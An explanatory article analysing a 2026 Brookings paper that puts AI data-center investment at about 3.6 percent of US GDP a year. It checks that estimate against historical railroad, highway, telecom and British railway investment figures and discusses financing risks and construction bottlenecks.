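# AI investment compared with the railroad, highway and telecom booms

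## What does the 2026 Brookings paper say about AI and earlier investment booms?

An investment boom is a period of years when a country invests an unusually large share of its output in one new kind of asset. The United States had such booms when companies built the railroads in the nineteenth century, governments built the interstate highways from the 1950s on, and telecommunications companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country in the late 1990s. Another is now under way in artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running AI models takes very large numbers of specialized computer chips, and technology companies are building data centers to house them and provide the electricity and cooling they need.

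The railroad and telecom booms ended in crashes, but the highway program did not. Lenders to AI data centers and shareholders in the companies that build them therefore have reason to compare the current boom with the earlier ones.

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (September 2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that building AI data centers in the United States will cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications took during their buildouts.

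Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the paper for the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, a journal of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Authors present drafts at the journal's twice-yearly conference, and Brookings publishes the final versions with comments several months later. Van Nieuwerburgh presented his at the meeting of September 24–25, 2026, so the 3.63 percent share comes from a conference draft and may still change. In an earlier draft, dated March 20, 2026, he put the total at $8.2 trillion and the share at 2.8 percent. The views in the paper are his own, since Brookings takes no institutional positions.

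### What the money buys

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, usually in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh treats a 200 MW campus as the typical project. Such a campus would use about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households, and he puts its cost at roughly $8.2 billion.

About $5.6 billion of that goes on computing equipment, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The chips are mounted in racks the size of a large refrigerator, and a 200 MW campus holds about 1,170 racks. A current AI rack from the chipmaker Nvidia draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack in an older data center. That much power in so small a space produces more heat than moving air can remove, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips.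 Many existing data centers cannot take these racks without extensive rebuilding, which is one reason companies are building new ones.

The building and its cooling systems cost another $2.2 billion. The remaining $0.4 billion pays for substations, high-voltage lines and the connection to the grid. Computers account for two thirds of the total cost.

At these prices, a gigawatt costs about $41 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 GW of new capacity by 2032, based on assumptions about how many planned projects will go ahead. The United States has about 57 GW installed today, according to Howard Schneider's Reuters report *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* (2026).

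### What a share of GDP measures

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The investment share of GDP is the year's spending on a given kind of new physical asset, such as buildings, track or machines, divided by GDP. Economists do not count buying shares, or a rise in their price, as investment in this sense.

Spread evenly over eight years, $10.3 trillion of investment in AI data centers would be about $1.3 trillion a year. That is 3.63 percent of U.S. GDP, assuming an average GDP of around $35 trillion over the period, as the estimate implies.

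Economists compare investment booms as shares of GDP because dollar totals from different centuries are hard to compare. Prices were far lower in 1880 and the economy was far smaller, so even an enormous railroad program looks small in the dollars of the time. Dividing by GDP corrects for both differences. It also gives a rough idea of how much a boom strains the rest of the economy, since money that goes into data centers is not available for houses, factories or government bonds. Courtenay Brown pointed out in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Axios, 2026) that the builders now compete for funds with home buyers and with a federal government that borrows about $2 trillion a year.

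The measure doesn't show how much the boom contributes to economic growth. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign-made server, investment and imports rise by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) simulated the data center boom with the Federal Reserve's large economic model. He found that the buildout by itself had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of what the companies invest in comes from abroad. Furman also counts the boom among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history, which is consistent with his result because a very large investment share can have a small effect on output. He notes that the result comes from a single model, and it leaves out any gains from using AI.

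These percentages are annual averages, so they don't show which boom was larger in total. Railroad investment averaged 2.24 percent of GDP a year for the 21 years from 1870 through 1890, which adds up to about 47 percent of one year's output. AI investment at 3.63 percent a year for eight years adds up to about 29 percent. AI investment is larger per year, but its total would exceed the railroads' only if it continued at a similar pace well beyond 2032.

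### The earlier booms beside AI

The table lists the averages from the Brookings paper. The exact figures for railroads and telecom appear in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Schneider gives the highway figure as "a bit more than 1%". Van Nieuwerburgh also compares AI with canals and electrification, which he ranks below the railroads. In his March draft, electrification averaged about 1.1 percent over 1905–1925.

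| Boom | Period | Average investment per year, percent of GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24 | historical estimate |
| Interstate highways | from the 1950s | about 1.1 | historical estimate |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10 | historical estimate |
| AI data centers | 2025–2032 | 3.63 | mostly forecast |

By these numbers, AI's share is more than three times that of telecom or the highways and about 60 percent larger than that of the railroads. Brown reported that Van Nieuwerburgh gave reporters a rounder figure, describing AI as "50% larger" than the railroad boom.

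Only the railroad boom comes close to AI in size, so the ranking depends mostly on the railroad figure. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), who has written a book on the railroad boom of the 1870s, puts railroad investment in that decade at about 2 to 3 percent of GDP. The Brookings figure falls within his range, but at the top of the range AI's lead would shrink to about a fifth. Van Nieuwerburgh has also said that he compiled the historical figures on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low.

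The last column is just as important, because the three historical rows cover past spending while the AI row covers spending that Van Nieuwerburgh projects through 2032. Only one of that row's eight years was complete at the time of the conference. On the second day of the conference, Josh Marshall, the editor of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote in the site's *The AI Economy* that AI is "already" the largest infrastructure build in American history, but an average that includes years of projected spending can't show that.

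Company accounts give some idea of AI investment so far. Van Nieuwerburgh follows five of the hyperscalers, the big cloud and technology companies that spend the most on data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook) and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to above $400 billion in 2025, and he expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026. That is roughly 1.3 percent of American GDP in 2025 and 2.5 percent in 2026. These ratios are crude, because the five companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, while other firms build data centers too. Still, they suggest that AI investment was well below the railroad average in 2025 and may have drawn level with it in 2026. To average 3.63 percent over the whole period, it has to keep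 rising and then stay high for years.

### Profits, shares and borrowing

Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper starts with the size of a boom, but most of its argument is about who pays for it. The argument relies on a few basic ideas from finance.

A company can pay for a new data center out of operating cash flow, the cash its existing business brings in. If the data center turns out to be worth little, the owners lose that money but owe nothing more. The company can also sell new shares, or equity. The buyers become part owners, who gain if the project does well but have no right to their money back if it does not. Or the company can borrow. It must then pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates, however little the data center earns, and it may go bankrupt if it cannot. The lender then loses money too, and if the lender is a bank or a pension fund, the loss may also affect its depositors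 or pensioners.

Leverage is the share of an asset's value that is financed by debt. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, a joint venture between Meta and an investment firm borrowed $27 billion for Hyperion, a data center project for Meta worth about $30 billion, which is leverage of 90 percent. If the project lost a tenth of its value, the owners would lose their entire $3 billion. Without a guarantee from Meta, the lenders would bear any further loss. Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 was 25 percent, measured by the book value of its equity, so its assets could lose three quarters of their recorded value and still cover its debts.

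For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centers mainly out of cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They would have to cover the difference from reserves or outside financing. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, anticipated this change in January. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) described a move "from cash flows to debt".

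### How far Van Nieuwerburgh goes

Van Nieuwerburgh does not call the AI boom a bubble or claim that it already poses a systemic risk (a danger to the financial system as a whole). In the March draft, he wrote that such a conclusion would be "premature" and that the useful question was under what conditions the risks could become systemic.

His position in September was similar. In passages that Schneider quotes, he wrote that financial distress was not necessarily imminent and that strong growth in the use of AI could support the planned data centers. But he also saw "meaningful downside risk" if expectations change, because demand is uncertain, the technology moves fast, projects run into delays and leverage is high. He estimated that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors the return they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around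 $100 billion. To close that gap, revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent every year.

Before the conference, he told reporters, "Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," and said he expected prices to collapse when it came, Brown reported. That forecast has no date, but it goes further than "meaningful downside risk". He also said that the opacity of the separate legal entities that now borrow for data centers reminded him somewhat of the subprime mortgage crisis, which set off the recession of 2007–2009. He was comparing how hard it is to see who holds the risk, not forecasting losses on that scale.

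He expects a glut because real estate developers overbuild in every cycle and he sees no reason for this one to be different. That argument would apply equally if AI investment were 1 percent of GDP instead of 3.63 percent.

The comparison with earlier booms may not be sound, because it sets a forecast for AI beside historical estimates that Van Nieuwerburgh did not compile in a uniform way. The size of a boom also may not predict how it ends. The interstate highways and the telecom networks each took about 1.1 percent of GDP a year, but only the telecom boom ended in a crash.

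## How does the paper reach 3.6 percent of GDP a year for AI?

Van Nieuwerburgh multiplies the cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity by the number of gigawatts he expects companies to build, then divides the result by GDP. The number of gigawatts is the hardest of these figures to predict.

### The cost of a gigawatt

The cost comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200 MW campus, which he prices at $8.2 billion. In his March draft, he used a construction cost of $11 million per megawatt for the building, which gives $2.2 billion. He now estimates the cost of the computers from the power supply. He assumes that a campus draws 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, because cooling and other systems also need power. That leaves about 167 MW for the computers, enough for about 1,170 of Nvidia's current racks. At $4 million each, the racks make up about $4.7 billion of the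 $5.6 billion he allows for computing equipment. The rest would cover items such as networking and storage.

Adding $0.4 billion for the power supply brings the cost to $41 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates vary widely. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein put the cost at $36 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at $60 billion to $80 billion, according to a column EMSNow reprinted as *AI dreams crash into stark $7 trln reality*. The Information has reported a lower figure from Huang of up to $50 billion. If nothing else changed, Bernstein's figure would reduce AI's average share of GDP from 3.63 percent to about 3.2 percent, while $60 billion would raise it to about 5.3 percent.

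Judging by sale prices, $11 million per megawatt for the building may be a little low. According to MSCI, a financial data company, the most common price range for data centers sold in 2025 was $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. The Hyperion deal implied just over $15 million. But buyers also pay for the land, the power connection and the developer's profit, so sale prices should be higher than construction costs.

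Van Nieuwerburgh uses the $41 billion for 2025 and raises it by 4 percent a year, so a gigawatt costs about $54 billion by 2032. He explained this assumption in an interview with Brookings on October 8. Xu Chao's (许超) *史上最大投资潮* ("The largest investment wave ever", 2026), written for the news site Wallstreetcn, includes a Chinese transcript.

His interviewer, Aaron Klein of Brookings, thought the paper kept the cost roughly constant and wondered how that fitted with computing power getting cheaper every few years. Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out the 4 percent rise and explained that he measures data centers by their power, not by the calculations they can do. A better chip does more with each watt, but a rack of the newest chips can still cost more than a rack of old ones. He also expects cheaper computing to increase demand for it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. One developer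 had told him the line of uses waiting for computing power was "12 miles long".

This is a reasonable defense of the cost per gigawatt but a weaker defense of the number of gigawatts, because companies will need fewer gigawatts if chips improve faster than demand grows.

### Which projects get built

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh based his capacity figure on announced and planned projects. He used data from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a government research laboratory, which had combined commercial listings of data centers with data on power lines and fiber. He concluded that American data center capacity could grow by as much as 200 GW, and he estimated the cost of all of it, as if companies would finish every project.

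He has since added a model of which projects companies will finish. The model uses information on thousands of planned and actual projects from a consulting firm that follows the industry, according to *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026), a commentary for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. EconoTimes published the results from the Brookings version, and the shares in the last column are based on those results.

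| Outcome in the model | Capacity, GW | Share of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Completed 2025–2032 | 182.8 | 35 percent |
| Completed after 2032 | 117.2 | 22 percent |
| Never completed | 226.9 | 43 percent |

The whole pipeline is about 527 GW, nine times what the United States has today. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to build a little over half of it, and only about a third by 2032.

It is hard to say whether writing off 43 percent of the pipeline is cautious enough, because developers have never planned on this scale before.

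The size of the pipeline is uncertain. Public statements add up to roughly 110 GW of planned projects, according to the column in EMSNow. TMIA, which tracks large data centers, counted 190 GW across 777 projects announced since 2024. If 190 GW were the whole pipeline, companies would have to finish nearly all of it by 2032, or announce many more projects soon, to match Van Nieuwerburgh's figure.

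His path is also steeper than a recent projection by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, which expects American data centers to need 194 GW by 2035, Inside Climate News reported. The firm had raised that estimate by 83 percent in six months. Adding 183 GW to today's 57 GW would give the country 240 GW by 2032. Data centers don't always use all of their capacity, but even at 80 percent use they would roughly reach BloombergNEF's 2035 level three years early.

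### Does the total include replacement chips?

Some of the chips companies installed in 2025 may wear out or become obsolete before 2032. Replacing them would cost money without adding any gigawatts, so it matters whether the $10.3 trillion includes that cost.

A rough reconstruction suggests that it does not. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. If companies completed the same amount every year and the cost per gigawatt rose by 4 percent a year, they would spend about $8.6 trillion. That leaves $1.7 trillion for work done by the end of 2032 on the 117 GW that companies would finish later. This is a little over a quarter of what those projects would cost at 2032 prices, which is plausible for sites where construction has begun but most of the chips haven't arrived.

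New campuses can therefore account for the whole sum. If companies finished more of the capacity late in the period, when costs are higher, the sum would leave even less for replacements. Total spending on AI data centers could then exceed $10.3 trillion, by an amount that depends on how long chips last.

### From dollars to a share of GDP

The 3.63 percent share depends on how fast GDP grows. The estimate implies an average GDP of about $35.5 trillion. GDP was just under $31 trillion in 2025, so it would need to grow about 4 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, to reach that average.

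Faster growth would lower the share, though not by much. In the interview that Xu transcribed, Van Nieuwerburgh said that 5 percent nominal growth (3 percent inflation plus 2 percent real growth) would reduce it to about 3.5 percent. If AI pushed real growth up to 4 percent, the share would still be about 3 percent. Simple division gives about 3.3 percent in that last case if spending is the same every year, and closer to 3 percent if companies spend more in the later years, when the economy is largest.

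The length of the period matters more than the growth rate. If companies spent the $10.3 trillion over ten years instead of eight, the share would fall to about 2.8 percent with 4 percent growth. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft spread $8.2 trillion over eight years, but in *Data Centers*, the webinar series Markus' Academy's summary of his talk on that draft, the same sum is spread over "roughly a decade".

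### Three versions

The estimate has changed twice since March. The latest version comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, which is newer than the Brookings draft. NBER circulates economists' research before journals publish it.

| Version | New capacity by 2032 | Investment | Percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft, March 20 | up to 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8 |
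| Brookings conference draft, September 4 | 183 GW, plus work on later projects | $10.3 trillion | 3.63 |
| NBER working paper, October 5 | 188 GW | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2 |

The total rose by $2.1 trillion between March and September, even though the capacity fell. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied 200 GW by a constant cost of $41 billion per GW. By the reconstruction above, lowering the capacity to 183 GW cut the total by about $0.7 trillion, while raising the cost each year added about $1.1 trillion and including work on projects due after 2032 added about $1.7 trillion. The September draft also assumes slower nominal GDP growth than the 5 percent he used in March, but this explains only about 0.1 of the 0.8 percentage point rise in the share of GDP.

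Greenstein describes the October version as a 188 GW buildout "completed by 2032" that needs nearly $9 trillion. With costs rising by 4 percent a year, 188 GW alone would cost about $8.9 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh may have made several changes, but the most likely explanation for the drop is that he no longer counts early spending on projects that companies will finish later. If so, the drop does not reflect greater pessimism about construction.

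The podcast page for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) gives 3.63 percent, and in the interview Van Nieuwerburgh called 3.6 percent his central estimate.

Greenstein, an economist, objects to treating any of these numbers as a forecast. He calls the capacity model a scenario, which shows what would happen if certain assumptions held. A forecast would have to include the likelihood of those assumptions, given prices, bottlenecks and politics. He thinks investment of nearly 3 percent of GDP is unlikely because it would require a huge shift of labor and materials into data centers, but he considers half of the 3.2 percent plausible.

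If companies spent half of the projected $10.3 trillion by 2032, AI investment would be 1.6 percent of GDP a year. That is still more than the Brookings figure for telecom, but well below the 2.24 percent for railroads. AI would fall below the railroad figure if companies spent less than about $6.4 trillion.

### Spending so far

The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure should total at least $1.2 trillion across 2025 and 2026 if they spend what Van Nieuwerburgh projects for this year. Fortune (2026), reporting on a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, put the AI-related part at more than $1 trillion.

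If all $1.2 trillion counted toward the $10.3 trillion, companies would have to spend another $9.1 trillion from 2027 through 2032, or about $1.5 trillion a year. That is nearly twice the hyperscalers' projected spending for 2026, and a little over 4 percent of GDP. The average of 3.63 percent therefore understates how much annual investment would still have to rise.

Not all of the $1.2 trillion counts, because some of it is spent abroad or on things other than AI. This is partly why estimates for 2026 differ. *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research, includes a sample report that puts the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $734 billion. That total includes some leases, and the companies don't all define their spending the same way. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend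 about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, which it puts at about 2 percent of GDP.

The hyperscalers' accounts also omit some AI investment. When a company leases a building, the owner pays for the construction, so the cost may not appear in the tenant's capital expenditure. Some large builders, such as xAI, are also not among the five hyperscalers. xAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center, at an estimated 950 MW, according to the research group Epoch AI.

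Alphabet's capital expenditure was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the report in *FinanceHarness*. At that pace, it would spend about $180 billion in a year. About 60 percent of the quarter's spending went on servers and 40 percent on data centers and networking equipment. That is roughly in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, where computing equipment accounts for two thirds of the cost.

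### What could slow construction

To add 183 GW in eight years, companies would have to complete an average of 23 GW a year. So far they seem to be well short of that. By early September, they had delivered only about 5 GW of the roughly 16 GW announced in the United States for 2026, according to *AI Bottlenecks* (The Transcript, 2026). TMIA also counted 16 GW due in 2026 and found no visible sign of construction for about 11 GW of it, even though a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

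The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes a similar, widely reported estimate that only 5 GW of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026 is under construction, arguing that the 12 GW total is wrong by a large factor. Spending figures give some support to the view that the low counts miss a lot of capacity. Even if a third of this year's $800 billion went abroad or to other things, the rest would pay for about 12 GW, though that is still only about half the yearly average that Van Nieuwerburgh's path requires.

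Electricity is the most obvious limit. If a 200 MW campus uses as much as 170,000 average households, 183 GW would use as much as 155 million, which is more households than the country has. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that developers can wait several years for grid connections and permits, and that in many places power now limits construction more than land does. SemiAnalysis criticizes the low counts but also reports delays, including at a site for Oracle that slipped to 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline. According to the report in *FinanceHarness*, the International Energy Agency expects that shortages of transmission lines, transformers, cables and generating capacity could delay about a fifth of planned projects.

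A shortage of chips could delay projects even where there is enough power. American companies import a large share of their AI hardware, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes, so the buildout depends on how fast factories abroad can expand.

Local opposition has also become a serious obstacle. Inside Climate News reported that almost every major project now meets resistance from people nearby, who worry about the land, power and water it would use. Economists warned in CBS News's *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) that the backlash could cut off an important source of investment.

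If a town rejects a data center, the developer may build it in the next county instead, so local resistance may not reduce the national total by much. A statewide pause would be harder to avoid. EconoTimes reported in November that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants one on new data center construction. Even if a pause canceled no projects, it would lower the AI figure if it delayed spending past 2032.

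## Are the figures for railroads, highways and telecom comparable with the AI figure?

Even if companies build everything Van Nieuwerburgh expects, AI's place in the ranking still depends on the figures for the earlier booms. Most of those figures changed considerably between March and September, even though they describe spending that happened long ago.

### What changed between the drafts

The March column below comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's first draft. The September column combines the exact railroad and telecom figures that EconoTimes published with the rounder ones he gave in the October interview that Xu transcribed. All figures are percentages of GDP per year.

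| Boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66 |
| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | about 0.5 |
| Highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | about 1.1 |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| AI data centers | 2.8 | 3.63 |

Electrification's share fell by more than half and highways' by almost a third, while telecom's rose by more than a third. In the March figures, the highway share was twice the telecom share, but by September the two were level. Only the railroads kept their place. AI's lead over them grew from 17 percent to 62 percent, mostly because the AI figure rose. With the October working paper's figure of 3.2 percent, the lead would be 43 percent.

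The March draft cites no sources for its historical figures, so the reasons for the changes are partly guesswork. For telecom, both drafts cover the same years, so Van Nieuwerburgh must have changed what he counts or where he gets the numbers. Telecom service companies raised their capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to a peak of $121 billion in 2000, or from about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, and then cut it sharply. An average that includes both the rise and the fall should be well below the peak, so 0.8 percent looks about right for these companies. A figure of 1.10 percent probably requires a broader measure, such as the one in the official national accounts, which count communications equipment bought by any business, including a bank's office network. The data for these years are good, and the choice of definition matters more than any error in them.

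The highway figures have a similar problem, because both of Van Nieuwerburgh's numbers are too high to cover only the interstates and must include other roads. Federal officials estimated in 1991 that the whole interstate system had cost about $129 billion, and American GDP from 1956 through 1973 totaled roughly $14 trillion. Even if governments had paid the entire bill in those 18 years, the interstates would have averaged only 0.9 percent of GDP. He may have used the national accounts category for highways and streets, which covers everything from interstates to city streets. In the interview he dated the lower figure to the 1950s, when interstate construction was only getting started, so a change of period may explain part of the drop.

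The estimate for electrification may have fallen because it used a narrower definition. An economist can count only power stations and lines, or also include the motors and wiring that customers installed.

The change of starting year is enough to explain the difference for railroads. If both averages come from the same series, railroad investment must have averaged about 3.1 percent of GDP in 1865–1869, the five years that Van Nieuwerburgh dropped. That is plausible, because companies were building the first transcontinental line then.

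### How good are the railroad estimates?

The railroad figure matters most for AI's rank. The standard source for railroad spending in the decades after the Civil War is a reconstruction that the economist Melville Ulmer made for the NBER in the 1950s. He described his method in *The Nature and Limitations of the Data* (1954).

Federal statistics on the railroads' capital expenditure cover only the years after 1911. For earlier years, Ulmer drew samples from the reports of state railroad commissions. These covered between 20 and nearly 70 percent of the total, on average for every third year. He estimated the missing years from changes in the miles of track in operation, after adjusting for prices. He called this an "admittedly poor" indicator. Companies spend money on a line before it opens, and a new station or a second-hand locomotive adds no miles.

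Ulmer then tried the same method on 1912–1928, a period for which he knew the true figures. His estimates for single years were wrong by 13 percent on average and by 46 percent in the worst year, and in seven of sixteen cases they moved in the wrong direction. His five-year averages were wrong by 7 percent on average and by 18 percent at most. He expected smaller errors for the nineteenth century, when more of the money went into new lines, but could not prove it.

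An error of 7 percent would change Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad average by about 0.16 percentage points, far too little to close the gap with the AI figure.

The railroads' own books are less reliable, because companies often recorded their property at more than it had cost. From July 1880 through June 1890, the book value of road and equipment rose by $3.5 billion. In *The Flow of Money Capital* (1954), Ulmer estimated that actual spending, including land, was $2.75 billion, or 22 percent less. GDP averaged about $12.5 billion a year in that decade, so the railroads' share was 2.2 percent by Ulmer's estimate and 2.8 percent by book value.

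The denominator is GDP, which nobody measured in the nineteenth century. Later estimates rely heavily on the economist Robert Gallman, who worked mainly from federal censuses taken ten years apart. He published decade averages and distrusted his figures for single years as a guide to booms and slumps.

Ulmer's and Gallman's work can be combined to check Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings figure of 2.24 percent of GDP. In Ulmer's table, spending on road and equipment averages about $230 million a year from 1872, when the table begins, through 1890. GDP rose from roughly $8 billion in the early 1870s to $15 billion in 1890 and averaged near $11 billion, which makes railroad investment about 2.1 percent of GDP. The share would be 2.3 percent if average GDP was $10 billion and 1.9 percent if it was $12 billion, so the Brookings figure falls within this range.

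For the years before the Civil War, historians mostly use the estimates that Albert Fishlow published in 1965. He had to piece them together from company reports and other scattered records, so his figures for the 1850s are probably rougher than Ulmer's.

The railroad and AI figures match fairly well in two respects. Ulmer's table leaves out land, as does Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, which consists of construction, equipment and power connections. Both figures also mostly cover new assets. The railroads scrapped very little before 1890, so nearly all of their spending added something new, and the AI figure seems to cover only new campuses, not replacement chips.

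### Locomotives and servers

In the October interview, Van Nieuwerburgh said his railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives, freight cars and passenger cars. He also said that railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years. He added that he was not aiming for false precision, and that the boom is very large in any case.

The comparison is uneven because the railroad figure leaves out locomotives while the AI figure includes servers, even though a railroad needs trains as much as a data center needs servers. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the total cost of AI investment. Without it, AI investment would average about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad figure and close to the September figures for highways and telecom.

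This version probably understates AI's relative size. Telecom companies also bought large amounts of electronics, so removing servers from the AI figure but leaving those electronics in the telecom figure creates a new mismatch. It makes more sense to add locomotives back to the railroad figure. Ulmer's series includes them. In *Long-Term Trends* (1954), he described it as covering all the railroads' physical property, and his tables are for "road and equipment". Yet it gives about 2.1 percent, slightly less than Van Nieuwerburgh's figure without rolling stock. The two estimates must differ in other ways, but nothing here suggests that locomotives would close the gap with AI. They would have to add 1.4 percentage points, or more than 60 percent of what the railroads spent on everything else.

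### Boom years and slump years

A more serious problem is that the averages cover different parts of a boom. The railroad average covers 21 years, including the slump of the mid-1870s, when Ulmer's figures show spending falling to about a third of its earlier level. The telecom average also includes the crash, running to 2003. The AI average covers eight years in which spending mostly rises, and Van Nieuwerburgh's central estimate includes no slump. If AI investment collapsed in 2029, the average over the same eight years would be much lower.

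A fairer comparison uses the strongest years of each boom. Ulmer (1954) wrote in *Long Cycles* that railroad investment came in "towering waves", and the first wave in his data was the highest relative to the economy. Railroads spent an average of $318 million a year from 1870 through 1874, nearly 4 percent of GDP.

On Van Nieuwerburgh's path for AI, companies would still have to spend roughly $9.1 trillion from 2027 through 2032. As an approximation, if annual spending rose by the same amount each year from $800 billion in 2026, it would reach about $2 trillion in 2032, or 5 percent of GDP. It would average about 4.3 percent of GDP from 2028 through 2032, only slightly more than in the railroads' best five years. With the smaller total in the October working paper, the AI average for those years would be about 3.6 percent, which is below the railroad figure.

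Railroad investment stayed high for longer than five years. Combining the 3.1 percent implied for 1865–1869 with nearly 4 percent for 1870–1874 gives about 3.5 percent for the decade. This figure is rough because it joins two sets of estimates, but it nearly matches AI's projected average over eight years. Much of AI's lead in the Brookings comparison therefore comes from averaging railroad investment over two decades.

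Single years are harder to compare. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz gives a railroad peak of 6 percent of GDP in 1870, citing Ulmer's 1960 book. That would be about $470 million, which is possible because the railroads could still have reached Ulmer's five-year average by spending about $280 million in each of the next four years. But the 6 percent figure relies on the kind of yearly estimate that Ulmer considered rough. Van Nieuwerburgh's "above 4 percent" is safer. Both figures are well above AI's level in 2026, which is about 2.5 percent even if all of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is counted.

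### Share of all investment

Some economists prefer to compare a boom's spending with total investment rather than GDP, because a boom may strain an economy more if that economy invests little to begin with.

Before subtracting depreciation, the United States invests about a fifth of its GDP today, roughly the same share as in the 1870s and 1880s. AI would account for about 18 percent of this gross investment over 2025–2032, compared with about 11 percent for the railroads and 5 to 6 percent for telecom in their own periods. Because total investment is a similar share of GDP now as it was then, AI's lead over the railroads is about the same whether measured against investment or GDP.

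The result changes if the total is net investment, what remains after subtracting the wear and aging of existing assets. A rich country with many old buildings and machines spends most of its investment replacing them, so its net investment is small. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff (2026) wrote in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, an introduction to a podcast with the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI is on track to account for more than half of American net domestic investment by 2028 and two thirds by 2030.

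The railroads never came close to that in the years Ulmer covers. Their investment after depreciation averaged about $140 million a year from 1872 through 1890, or 1.3 percent of GDP. Net investment in the whole economy was probably above 10 percent of GDP at the time, so the railroads' share of it would have been at most about 13 percent.

Chips lose value much faster than railroad track, so AI's net investment is a good deal smaller than its spending. Subtracting depreciation from total investment but not from AI investment would overstate AI's share of net investment.

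### Britain's railway boom of the 1840s

Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI only with American booms. The best-known railway boom took place in Britain, where investors rushed to finance hundreds of new lines in the mid-1840s. The newsletter apersai (2026) puts British railway investment at its height at about 7 percent of GDP and half of all investment in the country. A newsletter is a weak source, but the 7 percent figure is plausible, because railway companies spent about £40 million in 1847, when Britain's national income was around £600 million.

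Seven percent of American GDP in 2026 would be about $2.2 trillion, nearly three times what the five hyperscalers are expected to spend that year. It is also more than the 5 percent that AI would reach in 2032 on the path sketched above. Britain's boom lasted only a few years, and its economy was much smaller and poorer than America's is today. Even so, calling AI the largest infrastructure boom in history, rather than in American history, requires a reason to exclude Britain's.

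### Why other estimates differ

Other writers disagree about whether AI investment is larger than railroad investment was. They mostly agree about how much the technology companies are spending, but they choose different railroad years and differ on whether to use averages, peaks or changes.

In May, Earthbound Report's *On AI and the railroads* (2026) repeated a comparison from The Wall Street Journal. The Journal put this year's AI spending by Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at $670 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP, and found the closest match in the American railroads of the 1850s. Relative to GDP, then, AI spending is about as large as in a railroad boom, and the comparison uses no forecast beyond the current year. Apersai gets 2.4 percent from a similar sum, partly because it uses a GDP of $29 trillion, which is a few trillion too low for 2026.

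Railroad investment in the 1850s may have been somewhat larger than the Journal's comparison implies. Apersai puts it at about 3 percent of American GDP for that decade. On a technology forum, a commenter called tripletao quoted a College of William & Mary working paper with similar figures of 2.49 percent for the 1830s, 2.51 percent for the 1840s, 2.93 percent for the 1850s and 4.31 percent for 1848–1854. As the commenter noted, the paper's wording is ambiguous. It refers to what railroad investment "in these and in preceding years" contributed to GDP, so the percentages may include delayed effects of earlier spending.

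The commenter was replying to someone who believed that railroad spending had peaked at about 20 percent of GDP. No estimate discussed here is close to that. That figure may be a garbled version of a remark by the investor Paul Kedrosky, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Kedrosky wrote in July 2025 that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was about 20 percent of the railroads' peak. If he had a peak of 6 percent in mind, AI's share would have been 1.2 percent, which agrees well with the hyperscalers' accounts for 2025.

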